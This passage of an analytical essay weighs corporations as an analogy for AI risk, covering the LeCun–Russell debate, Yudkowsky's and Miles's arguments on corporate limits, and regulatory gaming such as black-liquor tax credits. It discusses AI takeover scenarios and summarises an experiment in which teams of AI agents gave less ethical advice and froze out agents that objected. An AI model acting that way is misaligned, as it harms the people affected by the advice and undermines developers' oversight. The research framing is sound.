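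Boeglin's (2026) law review article *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* distinguishes two roles for law that LeCun treats as one. Law can be an umpire, which objects when an AI system misbehaves, or a coach, which gives the system a model to follow. Law mostly acts as an umpire for corporations, by penalizing them. LeCun's hope for machines depends on engineers building the right aims into them, which is closer to coaching. So even an excellent record of fining companies would not be direct evidence that his method for machines works.

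He also admitted that correcting corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". He may only have meant that AI was not a threat worth mentioning. But if he meant it literally, the remark is a problem for his own argument, because the method he cites as a precedent for controlling AI could end humanity when it fails. It is also a problem for Grace's later argument, which depends on the danger from corporations being clearly less than existential.

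### Facebook corrects itself

LeCun's main example was his own employer, Facebook. He said it had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over material from publishers.

Russell thought this proved his point. Facebook's platform, he said, was not especially smart, but it was very powerful because it reached billions of people for hours a day, "and yet they put the wrong objective function into it". He said the company could reset the objective, but he assumed that the platform was still optimizing a fixed one, inside a corporation whose own objective was profit, which he said "means we cannot switch it off".

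LeCun called the story unremarkable. He replied that incentives in business and government are only proxies, so somebody has to update them as loopholes and side effects appear. He suggested that he and Russell probably agreed that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives. They disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something that had an objective nobody could modify and was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

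They also agree that Facebook installed a bad objective and later replaced it, and that the damage in between was not fatal. But LeCun's example differs from his general claim in who made the correction. By his account, Facebook edited its own system without a legislature or court forcing it to. It acted as a sort of regulator only toward the publishers of clickbait, by removing their economic incentive. An easily editable objective is most useful to whoever has permission to edit it. If the harm is an externality, the owner has little reason to use that permission, and outsiders must again rely on law.

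LeCun also said that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat and which nobody designed. He said fossil fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier. He also said he had just attended a scientific meeting on climate control where the consensus was that even developing ways to dim sunlight was too dangerous, because the companies would use them as a reason to keep burning carbon. Climate change may well fall short of threatening human existence, but it is still a serious counterexample because it is a global harm that grew out of ordinary profit-seeking and that law has been slow to stop.

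Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and moderated much of the exchange, took a position between them. He agreed that people have much more control over machines than over each other, but noted that when agents were weak, mistakes in their objectives did limited, local damage. More powerful agents can more easily exploit a gap in the rules and do more harm when they do, so there is less time to react. That seems right, and it means that centuries of successful correction are evidence only about agents weak enough that people could correct them late and still avoid catastrophe.

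Bengio was also sceptical when LeCun proposed using AI to set the objectives of other AI. LeCun compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates examples and another scores how real they look. Bengio pointed out that such scoring networks tend to be biased, and a generator optimized against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output. This resembles edge instantiation, because the generator settles on whatever scores well. An AI regulator of this kind would have to keep learning as fast as the systems it regulated.

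### The argument returns in 2023

LeCun made the point about law again four years later, in a Twitter dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, gave a hostile summary in which LeCun thought superintelligent beings would pose zero risk because corporate law exists. A commenter objected that LeCun had claimed only that the problem looked manageable in a variety of ways and that developers could reconsider if things started to look bleak. But LeCun had also written that the worst possible outcome was that developers would find no good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them, which comes close to saying that there is no risk.

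Yudkowsky denied that companies are a precedent for superintelligence. "Humans really scale very poorly," he wrote, and he doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. If he is right, controlling Meta is poor practice for controlling something smarter than von Neumann. His argument also weakens the use of companies as a warning about superintelligence.

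Others accepted corporations as a precedent but questioned their record. Mowshowitz credits the researcher Daniel Eth with pointing out that early experience with large corporations went badly: the East India Company acquired armies and took control of a large share of the world's population. One commenter added that people worked out corporate law gradually, through many bloody failures. LeCun could accept this and reply that people did eventually work it out. The British state eventually took over the company's territories, so the failure was reversible for the institutions involved, though not for the people who died under the company's rule.

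The history of corporate law is much less comforting about irreversible failures. Another commenter imagined a button with equal chances of multiplying a company's revenue by ten and destroying the Earth. The commenter was sure that a corporation would press it, which is doubtful, because its directors would die too if the Earth were destroyed. But the commenter was right that no new law could arrive in time to fix the mistake.

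The objector who defended LeCun thought corporate law was a side issue. In the objector's view, the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop building AI if it could not make it safe. LeCun's method requires a visible problem and someone willing to act on it, but Grace's argument doesn't, because she was only asking defenders of the case for catastrophe to say what makes AI different from corporations.

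### Becoming more powerful than humanity

Jenner and Treutlein gave the most direct answer to that request. They wrote that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each one consists of a fairly small number of people, who would have to coordinate extremely well to threaten everyone else, but employees only partly share their company's aims and find it hard to coordinate. AI systems may not be limited in this way. Jenner and Treutlein therefore dropped Grace's definition of a superhuman system and argued that people will keep building more capable AI until some of it is able to disempower humanity.

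With this change, the record of corporations no longer counts against the argument, but the whole argument now depends on a forecast about AI capabilities, which that record cannot support either. Jenner and Treutlein still think economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long term, but far more slowly than AI is gaining in capability.

The level of capability needed for a takeover may also rise over time. A commenter on their reply compared AI systems to soldiers. Modern weapons have made each soldier far deadlier than the 168 men with whom the Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire in the 1530s. But no soldier could take even a small city alone, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Rising capability therefore does not imply that a single soldier will eventually be able to take over the world. Soldiers can seize power only by acting together, and many coups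 fail because the plotters cannot trust one another. Much of the risk from AI systems thus depends on whether they would cooperate against people, which copies of the same system might find easier than human plotters do.

One of the two conceded that their reply had not dealt well with this, but suggested that things could go badly even if no AI seized power. AI systems might obey the law in every way people could notice, while humans owned the economy on paper but found it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it. The commenter answered that people already deal with entities smarter than themselves, including large corporations, and are sometimes tricked by them, yet are much better off than in the Stone Age.

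That is probably the best evidence on this side of the debate, since it concerns how people have fared among powerful agents with different goals. But the trend may not continue. Someone replied to the commenter that pursuing a proxy harder may improve life up to some point and then make it worse. Goldilocks' Law, the result from Marklund and colleagues, describes the same pattern. If the pattern holds for corporations, they have not passed that point for most people, and we can't tell from their record where it is.

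### Why not governments?

Another reply to Grace questioned her choice of example. It argued that anyone who wants to know about the most powerful AI systems should look at the most powerful human organizations, and that the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any corporation. The reply gave the example of contact with a sister Earth where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family. If its inhabitants asked whether large organizations might be dangerous, it would be a mistake to tell them only about companies.

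Governments have built stockpiles of nuclear weapons and on several occasions have apparently come close to using them. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on many of their people. No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever, and the author thought it plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change either. When Grace's argument is applied to governments, its conclusion no longer looks absurd, because many sensible people worry that governments will cause a global catastrophe. The absence of one so far is limited comfort, since nobody would be left to record the worst cases, and the near misses are more informative.

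However, nuclear weapons are an imperfect example of what people fear from AI. Governments built them deliberately to deter or defeat enemies, not by pursuing a badly chosen target, and the danger comes largely from conflict between states. They support the view that a human organization can put all of humanity at risk, but give little support to the view that an imperfect objective leads it to do so. A commenter on the reply noted another difference, that governments are supposed to serve their citizens, while companies answer to their stakeholders.

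The objection exposes a weakness in using companies as reassurance. Governments would not let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, and the reply suggests that some companies would keep one if they could. The most powerful states may also hold back any company that threatens to become a rival. States therefore deserve part of the credit for the good record of corporations. That record can't show how an agent behaves when no higher power restrains it, which is the situation people fear with AI. Edge's otherwise cheerful essay on machine overlords similarly predicts that machines running companies will follow the rules, but considers machines running governments much more hazardous because governments make their own laws.

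This is a problem for LeCun in particular, because he listed governments among the entities that law corrects. Constitutions and elections correct some governments, but others write the law to suit themselves, and the people they govern have no higher authority to appeal to.

### Later versions

LeCun seems not to have given up the argument. In 2019 he said that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the debate was about "the sex of angels", and he used the same phrase in 2023. This dismissal was more reasonable in 2019, when he could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, than it is now that companies routinely use AI agents. In 2023 he also said that alignment would be manageable and less difficult than many claimed, which at least treats it as a problem that needs solving.

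LeCun also cited human leadership as a precedent. Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* that LeCun wrote that most people "have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", and that political, business and military leaders do it all the time. But an adviser usually depends on the leader for a job, and other advisers are watching. The example is better evidence that clever subordinates can be useful than that they would stay subordinate without those pressures.

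LeCun has also warned about corporations. Futurism reported that he saw powerful companies seizing control of AI as a far bigger threat than a hypothetical AI doomsday, and that he said the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were doing "massive corporate lobbying". This is consistent with his admission that correction sometimes fails. But if companies can lobby to shape the laws meant to correct them, those laws are a less reassuring model for AI.

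Grace later softened her objection. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists arguments for concern along with some replies. One argument is that competent AI systems with bad goals will take control. The version on the AI Impacts wiki still includes the reply that this argument seems to apply to corporations too, "so we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". In 2022 Grace had said that the argument proved too much. Asking for an explanation is closer to the concession she made then, and it is easier to defend. One reader of the list replied that no explanation was necessary because the answer was pretty obvious. Perhaps it is, but anyone who finds it obvious still has to say whether companies are harmless because they are weak, incoherent or restrained by other people, since AI systems may not share all three limits.

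## The view that corporations are too limited to be a fair test

Yudkowsky thinks that companies are weak, incoherent and restrained, and that a superintelligence would be none of these. If he is right, companies are little evidence for or against the danger of AI, because they lack most of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the two one ability at a time. Because intelligence comes in degrees, people can easily go from "a company can do things no single person can" to "a company is a sort of superintelligence", ignoring the size of the gap. Asking which particular abilities a company has makes that harder.

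### Aircraft, Go and chess

Companies do best at work that many people can share. Yudkowsky's example is that Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, adds the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence: collective (combining many minds), speed (thinking much faster) and quality (thinking better). Companies are closest to the collective kind. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

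Yudkowsky uses Go as an example of a task that people can't usefully divide. A company the size of Microsoft entering a Go match in 2010 would not have played much better than its strongest player, so it would have lost to the world champion. He also cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against "the World" in 1999.

That game was closer than the result suggests. More than 50,000 people voted on the World's moves, at about one move every two days, and Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the team's four official advisers, kept a running tree of everyone's analysis, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis showed that the position was then a draw with best play. The World lost because of a mistake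 on move 54, a move Krush had also recommended. Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had been reading the team's discussion board, though the team also had help from chess programs.

A more recent crowd did better. Michigan Public (2025) reported that some 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks. They had five coaches, and the game was a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The game nearly ended early, because 35% of the voters chose a fifth move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the sound alternative beat it by only 700 votes (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

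A well-organized crowd can play at roughly the level of the best individual, at least when it has plenty of time, though very few of its members could do so alone. This is rather better than Yudkowsky's use of the Kasparov game implies. One commenter on the AISafety.info article suggested that ordinary minds, organized cleverly enough, could imitate a deeper one, and Krush's tree looks like a small step toward that. But neither crowd won, and Yudkowsky claims only that groups don't play far above the level of their best members.

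### Mistakes that outsiders can see

A company can also plan, understand the wider situation and deceive people, because its employees can. But Yudkowsky thinks companies fall well short of what he calls efficiency. An agent's beliefs are efficient, relative to people, if people cannot predict which way it will be wrong. Its strategy is efficient if people cannot see a better way for it to reach its goals.

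The share price of a large company comes close to meeting the standard for beliefs, because anyone who spotted a predictable error could make money by trading on it. The company itself does not meet that standard, and its share price often falls after it does something stupid. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and the odds serve as a forecast. He suspects that the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Nobody knows of a comparable way to pool employees' knowledge when choosing a strategy, and companies often seem to be worse at strategy than their own chief executives.

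The edge instantiation argument is about the plan that scores highest. If a bystander can point to a more profitable plan than the one a company is following, the company has not found the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky gives no data here, though, and bystanders are often wrong about what would be profitable. Studies that compare the prices firms charge with the prices that would earn them the most are better evidence than anyone's impression that a merger was foolish.

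A company also can't do much to improve its own reasoning. It can hire, train and reorganize, but it can't change how its employees' brains work, and Yudkowsky observes that a company's attempts to improve itself tend to bog it down in bureaucracy. An AI might be able to rewrite its own algorithms, use the improved version to find further improvements, and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. He expects such an AI to need little from the people companies rely on, such as trading partners.

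His last point is that the people in a company have different goals. An executive, for example, may reject a profitable plan for fear of personal legal trouble. Even tobacco companies, which he thinks have at times behaved psychopathically toward the outside world, consist entirely of humans who might object to being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that would destroy everyone, including the directors. But he doesn't think most companies are well described as acting in unison to pursue something that every executive, employee and shareholder would hate.

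This is a good reason not to expect a company to cause human extinction on purpose, but it protects strangers much less. Tobacco employees did not balk at what cigarettes did to customers. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander gives the example of Facebook, whose staff know that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships but have no incentive to act on that knowledge.

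### Keeping the best of many ideas

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, tried to work out how much smarter a group gets as it grows. His model covers tasks like inventing a strategy, where people can't divide the work but can each make a suggestion. He assumes that the quality of suggestions follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds score between 80 and 120. The group collects one suggestion from each of its *n* members and keeps the best.

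The expected quality of the best suggestion is 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values of *m*, such as 0.564 for two draws and 2.508 for 100. For larger groups, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation *m* ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 3.24 for 1,000 draws.

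| People making suggestions | Expected quality of the best | Figure in Miles's video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 10 | 131 | |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |
| 10 billion | 229 | |

Miles's simulated figures are too low for the distribution he described and closer to what a standard deviation of 10 to 12 would produce. His conclusion still holds, because the returns diminish sharply with corrected figures too. Going from one person to ten adds 31 points, from ten to 100 adds 19, and from 100 to 1,000 adds 15. Miles left viewers to work out the figure for all of humanity. Ten billion people, somewhat more than are alive, would reach about 229.

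This curve does not apply to a mind that simply thinks better. If an AI's ordinary suggestion scored 200, Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula implies that a human team would need about two million members to match it on average, while the AI would need only one attempt. This example quantifies the difference between collective and quality superintelligence, although the model does not imply that anyone will build such an AI.

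People can easily infer too much from diminishing returns. In the comments on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post about whether organizations are already superintelligent, one reader said that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." A third pointed out that the term means only that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Science and industry have shown diminishing returns during the centuries when humanity achieved the most.

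The model also leaves out how members of real teams improve each other's suggestions. Krush's tree combined many players' ideas into lines of play that perhaps none of them would have found alone, whereas Miles's team keeps only the best entry.

As Miles says, the model overstates companies' abilities in two other ways. First, it treats people's ideas as independent, but colleagues tend to have similar training and make similar mistakes. If every pair of suggestions has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected best falls to 100 + 20*m*√(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people reach about 146, less than 100 independent people would.

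The model also assumes that somebody can tell which idea is best. Suppose instead that managers rate each suggestion, that their ratings have a correlation of *r* with its true quality, and that their errors are normally distributed. The suggestion they rate highest then has an expected quality of 100 + 20*rm*. Hiring more people to have ideas therefore does little for a company whose managers are poor at recognizing good ones. If *r* is 0.5, the idea they pick from a thousand has an expected quality of about 132, hardly better than the best of ten chosen by a perfect judge.

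Miles illustrates this with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to a professional commentator, but it more or less won the game. If a human adviser had suggested that move to a company playing Go, the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it.

This may be the most important limit for edge instantiation. Yudkowsky worries about solutions that no human would think of or recognize as an answer to the problem, and a company whose managers approve its plans will reject most of those, along with any brilliant ones. But this filter can still let through harmful plans that managers understand. A board can see how a tax dodge or a price-fixing scheme makes money, and nothing in Miles's argument rules out the board choosing one.

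### Throughput and reaction time

Yudkowsky says that a company has no basic speed advantage over its employees, even though a construction firm builds a house faster than one builder could. Miles explains this by distinguishing throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time a single piece of work takes from start to finish. A disk full of data sent through the post has high throughput but also high latency. An old dial-up internet connection has low latency, since the first bits arrive almost at once, but its throughput is so low that a large file takes a very long time.

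Adding employees to a company speeds up only the work they can divide among themselves. Suppose a decision needs 100 hours of research, which can be divided, and then 10 hours of discussion, in which each step depends on the one before. One person would need 110 hours, a hundred people would need 11, and a thousand would need 10.1. No number of people could finish in less than 10 hours. A single mind working 100 times faster than a human would finish in 1.1 hours, because it would speed up the discussion as well.

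Miles thinks companies are relatively controllable in large part because they react slowly, so even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. In the earlier example of the firm with two kinds of waste, the government could ban each new substitute until the cheap ones ran out. That works only if the firm takes longer to find a substitute than the government takes to ban it. A firm that could find and adopt a new process overnight would always stay ahead of the law.

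The word "sometimes" matters in his claim, because Stross's example of the late European cookie rule suggests that companies can already move faster than regulators in a field that changes quickly. Regulators are also groups of people, and they find it just as hard to speed up a chain of discussions. The contest has stayed fairly even because both sides think at human speed.

### When machines do the work

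To keep the comparison simple, Miles left out companies that use AI. That makes his argument clearer, but it now excludes a lot of companies. Yudkowsky's Go example depends on the same exclusion, since he set it in 2010. In 2016, a large company beat one of the world's best players by building AlphaGo.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations* disputed an argument by Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the brains in an organization can be no larger than a skull, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post replied that an organization includes its computers, which can also fill a warehouse. It added that an organization can pay for AI research, and so can improve its own thinking in a way that Yudkowsky's list of limits does not account for. The post also argued that people should be concerned about any such organization whose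 motives are very unlike human ones.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, extends the idea to firms staffed entirely by AIs. It argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and overlook the collective advantages of digital workers, which a firm could copy, merge and scale in ways that are impossible with humans. The essay puts the chance that it is roughly right about how such firms will work at 25%.

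Most of the limits on Yudkowsky's and Miles's lists would weaken in a firm like that. Its employees could think faster than people, so the firm could react faster. It could replace its whole workforce with a better version in an afternoon, which is much closer to rewriting its own reasoning than any management reform is. It could also act on a plan like AlphaGo's 37th move, if its directors had learned to trust the system that proposed it.

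Human approval would then be the main remaining limit. As long as directors must understand each important plan before it goes ahead, the firm can act no faster than they can read, and it will keep rejecting plans that make no sense to them. But this limit would be a policy, no longer a result of firms being made up of people. Directors could drop it, and they would have a reason to if a rival already had.

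Miles's point about similar ideas should apply more strongly to AI firms, since copies of one model presumably share most of their blind spots. If the suggestions of a thousand copies had a correlation of 0.9, the best one would on average score only about 20 points above the average for a single copy. The firm would have to rely on the model's quality or use several different models.

There is some early evidence on whether AI employees would balk. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. Ten of their twelve tasks were to give business advice in situations that resembled cases US federal agencies had brought against companies. One was about raising a regional bank's profits, and resembled a case in which a lender had raised its profits by discriminating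 against some borrowers. The other two were to write software, one for recommending news articles and one for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the researchers scored ethics against principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and the gap between teams and single agents was nearly half the length of the scale. Single agents refused more requests outright, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who scored a sample of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

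The way this happened should worry anyone who relies on Yudkowsky's point about employees. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Some of their colleagues objected by email. The others ignored the objections, then stopped writing to the objectors, so the final proposal went ahead without them. Human companies also sideline people who raise concerns, but a human employee can call a regulator.

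The effect depends on the model, however. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consulting and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two OpenAI models they tried. One scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other was bad at following the instructions for working in a team.

### Counting the evidence both ways

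Critics can object that people who hold this view accept evidence from companies only when it suits them. They treat a firm's evasion of a ban as confirmation that optimizers find loopholes, but if firms obey the law, or another century passes without firms destroying the world, they call firms too limited to be informative. Yudkowsky is open to this objection because he counted the evasion of laws as evidence for his theory.

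Probability theory rules out one version of this view, in which a firm's evasion of a rule counts as evidence for the loophole claim but a firm's compliance doesn't count against it. Suppose someone gives the claim even odds, and expects a firm to evade a new rule 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Seeing a firm evade the rule should then raise their confidence in the claim to two thirds, and seeing a firm comply should lower it to a quarter.

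The absence of a catastrophe doesn't favor either side, since both would expect it from optimizers as weak as companies. Yudkowsky is at least consistent about this, because he also refuses to treat companies as a warning. The charge of inconsistency has more force against someone who presents the oil industry as a preview of AI, as Russell does, and then answers Grace's objection by saying, with Jenner and Treutlein, that no company has a clear way to overpower humanity. That person can hold both positions only by using the oil industry as evidence for the claim about loopholes and not for the claim about catastrophe.

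The best reply to the critics is that this view makes predictions they can check. If weakness keeps firms away from extreme solutions, stronger firms should come closer to them. If other people's resistance also helps hold firms back, outcomes should be worse where that resistance is weaker. Both predictions can be tested by comparing existing institutions.

The prediction about capability is hard to test by comparing large firms with small ones. More capable firms also tend to be bigger and more famous, so they face more inspectors and journalists and have more reputation to lose, and the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of these restraints. A better test would follow the same company before and after it acquired better analysts or software, in a market whose rules stayed the same. It should measure how much of the available profit the company takes, or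 how often it finds a way round a rule. Overall good or harm would be a poor measure because, by Goldilocks' Law, the good an optimizer does can rise for a while even as it moves closer to the extreme.

Testing the prediction about restraint requires the opposite comparison, between firms of similar ability that face different amounts of resistance. Almost everyone in this debate, including LeCun, would expect firms to behave somewhat worse without law enforcement, so finding that they do would not favour Yudkowsky over his critics. How much worse they behave is more informative, because it helps show whether inspectors or the firms' own limited search for loopholes had been restraining them.

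The view would be less plausible if skilled firms left as much profit untouched as unskilled ones, or if capable agencies gamed their targets no more than incompetent ones. Its defenders could still say that superintelligence is different, but they could no longer cite companies and agencies as even a faint version of the problem.

Shen and colleagues' experiment is also relevant because it varied capability in two ways. Turning a single agent into a team made the system better at its business goals and moved it further from what its developers intended, as predicted. Replacing the model with a newer one nearly eliminated the difference between teams and single agents in how closely they followed those intentions in two of the three settings, along with most of the team's business advantage there. So the teams that stayed closest to the published principles also gained the least from being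 teams, and the newer model's training seems to have mattered at least as much as its ability.

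## What firms do when a rule blocks a profitable practice

In the example of the firm with two kinds of waste, bans worked only once the cheap substitutes had run out. Real industries differ in whether that happens. American paper mills, makers of refrigerant gas, multinationals with Irish subsidiaries and Volkswagen all found profitable ways round what lawmakers had intended. Volkswagen and the multinationals got round government attempts to stop a practice, while the paper mills and refrigerant makers collected government payments in ways nobody had planned for.

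Scholars of regulation described such contests well before anyone applied the idea to AI. The finance professor Edward Kane called them the *regulatory dialectic*, after Hegel's dialectic. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), he describes a rule as the thesis, the avoidance and lobbying it provokes as the antithesis, and the revised rule that results as the synthesis, which becomes the thesis of the next round.

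This resembles Yudkowsky's story of the AI that moves from heroin to cocaine, except that Kane's firms also lobby to change the rule. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane proposed that bank managers adapt faster, on average, than the managers of the agencies that supervise them, and that rapid economic change widens the gap. Miles thought companies were fairly controllable because they react slowly. If Kane is right, that slowness does little to make them controllable in a fast-moving industry, because their regulators are even slower.

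Doreen McBarnet, a socio-legal scholar, uses the term *creative compliance* for firms following the letter of the law while using ingenious accounting and corporate structures to hide their true economic condition. A practice that might be criminal under one legal structure can be lawful, or at least arguably lawful, under another. *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (McBarnet 2006) asked whether the government's response to the collapse of the energy company Enron would do anything to stop this.

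Kane's scheme has no last round, so we should ask whether the rounds ever stopped, and why, as well as how close each substitute was to the original practice.

### Diesel in the black liquor

Extracting pulp from wood leaves paper mills with a molasses-like liquid called black liquor. American mills have burned it for power since the 1930s, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Paper Industry Profits from 'Black Liquor' Tax Credits*. They needed no encouragement, since the liquid was already on site.

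In 2007, to promote cleaner fuel for road vehicles, Congress expanded a tax credit of 50 cents a gallon for companies that blended alternative fuels with conventional ones. But the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit* later pointed out that the credit also covered fuel burned in a furnace, that claims had no upper limit, and that a blend needed only 0.1% of a taxable fuel such as diesel. A company whose credit exceeded its fuel tax could collect the difference in cash.

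Pure black liquor did not qualify for the tax credit because it was not a blend. Late in 2008, some paper companies realized that adding a little diesel would make it eligible. For every thousand gallons of blend, a mill needed one gallon of diesel and could claim $499.50 for the other 999.

Official forecasters had expected the credit to cost $61 million a year. The Associated Press reported in 2009 that a preliminary new estimate put the figure at $3.3 billion, and that one company, International Paper, had received $71.6 million for a single month. The new estimate was also too low. Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013) counted $6.5 billion paid to 21 publicly traded companies and estimated a total of around $9 billion including private ones.

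Some environmental groups complained that a green subsidy was rewarding mills for burning extra fossil fuel. Industry representatives answered that the amount of diesel was tiny. That was true, but it also showed how little the government was getting for its money. Their better argument was that the credit protected jobs. The president of the steelworkers' union told lawmakers that 25 mills had closed in two years, and that the credit was the most compelling reason for keeping a number of others open. The credit probably did help keep some mills open, though Congress hadn't passed it for that purpose.

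The Senate Finance Committee drafted a proposal to exclude pulp by-products, but Congress had not adopted it when the credit expired at the end of 2009. The 2008 farm bill had already created a more generous credit of $1.01 a gallon for cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from the woody parts of plants. This time Congress acted early, using the health care legislation in March 2010 to exclude fuels that contained a lot of water, sediment or ash, which ruled out black liquor. Printing Impressions' *Paper Companies May Lose 'Black Liquor' Credit* put the expected saving at $24 billion over ten years.

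But the exclusion applied only to fuel sold or used after 2009, and the mills had burned billions of gallons in 2009. To earn the larger credit, that fuel had to count as a cellulosic biofuel, which under the statute had to meet the registration requirements of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA requires registration only for motor vehicle fuels, and black liquor is not one. In a June 2010 memorandum, *Cellulosic Biofuel and "Black Liquor" Producers*, lawyers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concluded that a fuel meets the requirements if the EPA does not require anyone to register it, so black liquor qualified. Dead Tree Edition's *IRS Brings Son of Black Liquor Back* (2010) noted that this contradicted earlier EPA guidance.

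A mill could not claim both credits for the same gallon, so companies began repaying the first, with interest, and claiming the second, which was larger. By the end of 2012, 12 of the 19 remaining listed companies had reported doing this, which brought them about $800 million in additional money.

This was a very close substitute. The mills had already burned the fuel, so they only had to change their paperwork.

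The companies left a lot of money unclaimed. At 50 cents a gallon, $6.5 billion corresponds to about 13 billion gallons, and an extra 51 cents on each would have come to roughly $6.7 billion before taxes and other costs. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the larger credit could only reduce a company's income tax, so firms with heavy losses had no use for it. Some firms had also not yet disclosed their plans, and companies could keep swapping until 2016.

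Later in 2010 Congress also barred crude tall oil, another pulp by-product, from the cellulosic credit. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which makes revenue estimates for Congress, had estimated that this would raise $1.85 billion over a decade. Pulp-Paperworld (2010), a trade publication, replied that tall oil could never have qualified, so the savings were imaginary and were claimed only to make a spending bill look affordable. If so, Congress, rather than the firms, was exploiting a rule in this case.

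The mills' rounds ended after one expiry date and one statute. Congress had an advantage over the government in the example of the two wastes, because the practice was profitable only while Congress was paying for it. Once the payments stopped, the mills went back to burning black liquor for the same reason they had before the payments began.

### Making a pollutant in order to destroy it

The refrigerant makers' case began with another payment, for cutting emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, let industrialized countries meet part of their commitments by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, through a scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Each credit stood for a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or of the amount of another gas that causes as much warming.

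Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. A tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory could earn around 12,000 carbon credits for each tonne it destroyed. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost less than €1 per credit, and the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At that peak, a factory could spend under €12,000 to destroy a tonne of the gas and earn credits worth about €288,000.

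Michael Wara, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) that the scheme was steering money meant for cutting emissions across the developing world into one industry. Rich countries had spent billions of dollars on the credits, while upgrading a factory cost only a couple of million dollars. Wara calculated that in some years the factories earned more than twice as much from credits as from the refrigerant.

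Overpaying for a cheap fix wastes money, but the factory still destroys the gas. Worse, a factory that earns carbon credits by destroying HFC-23 has a reason to produce more of it. It can make more refrigerant than it can sell at a good price, or run its process less efficiently so that each tonne of refrigerant comes with more HFC-23.

Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market specialist, looked for signs of this in data from registered projects. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, he found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it than in periods when they could. This is much better evidence than a suspiciously high total would be, because the industry and the technology were the same in both kinds of period.

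Extra waste gas does harm indirectly, because the factory destroys it and sells a credit that lets the buyer emit a tonne of carbon dioxide somewhere else. Destroying the gas offsets that emission only if the factory would have produced the gas anyway. If it made the gas to earn the credit, the atmosphere ends up with a tonne more carbon dioxide than it would have had.

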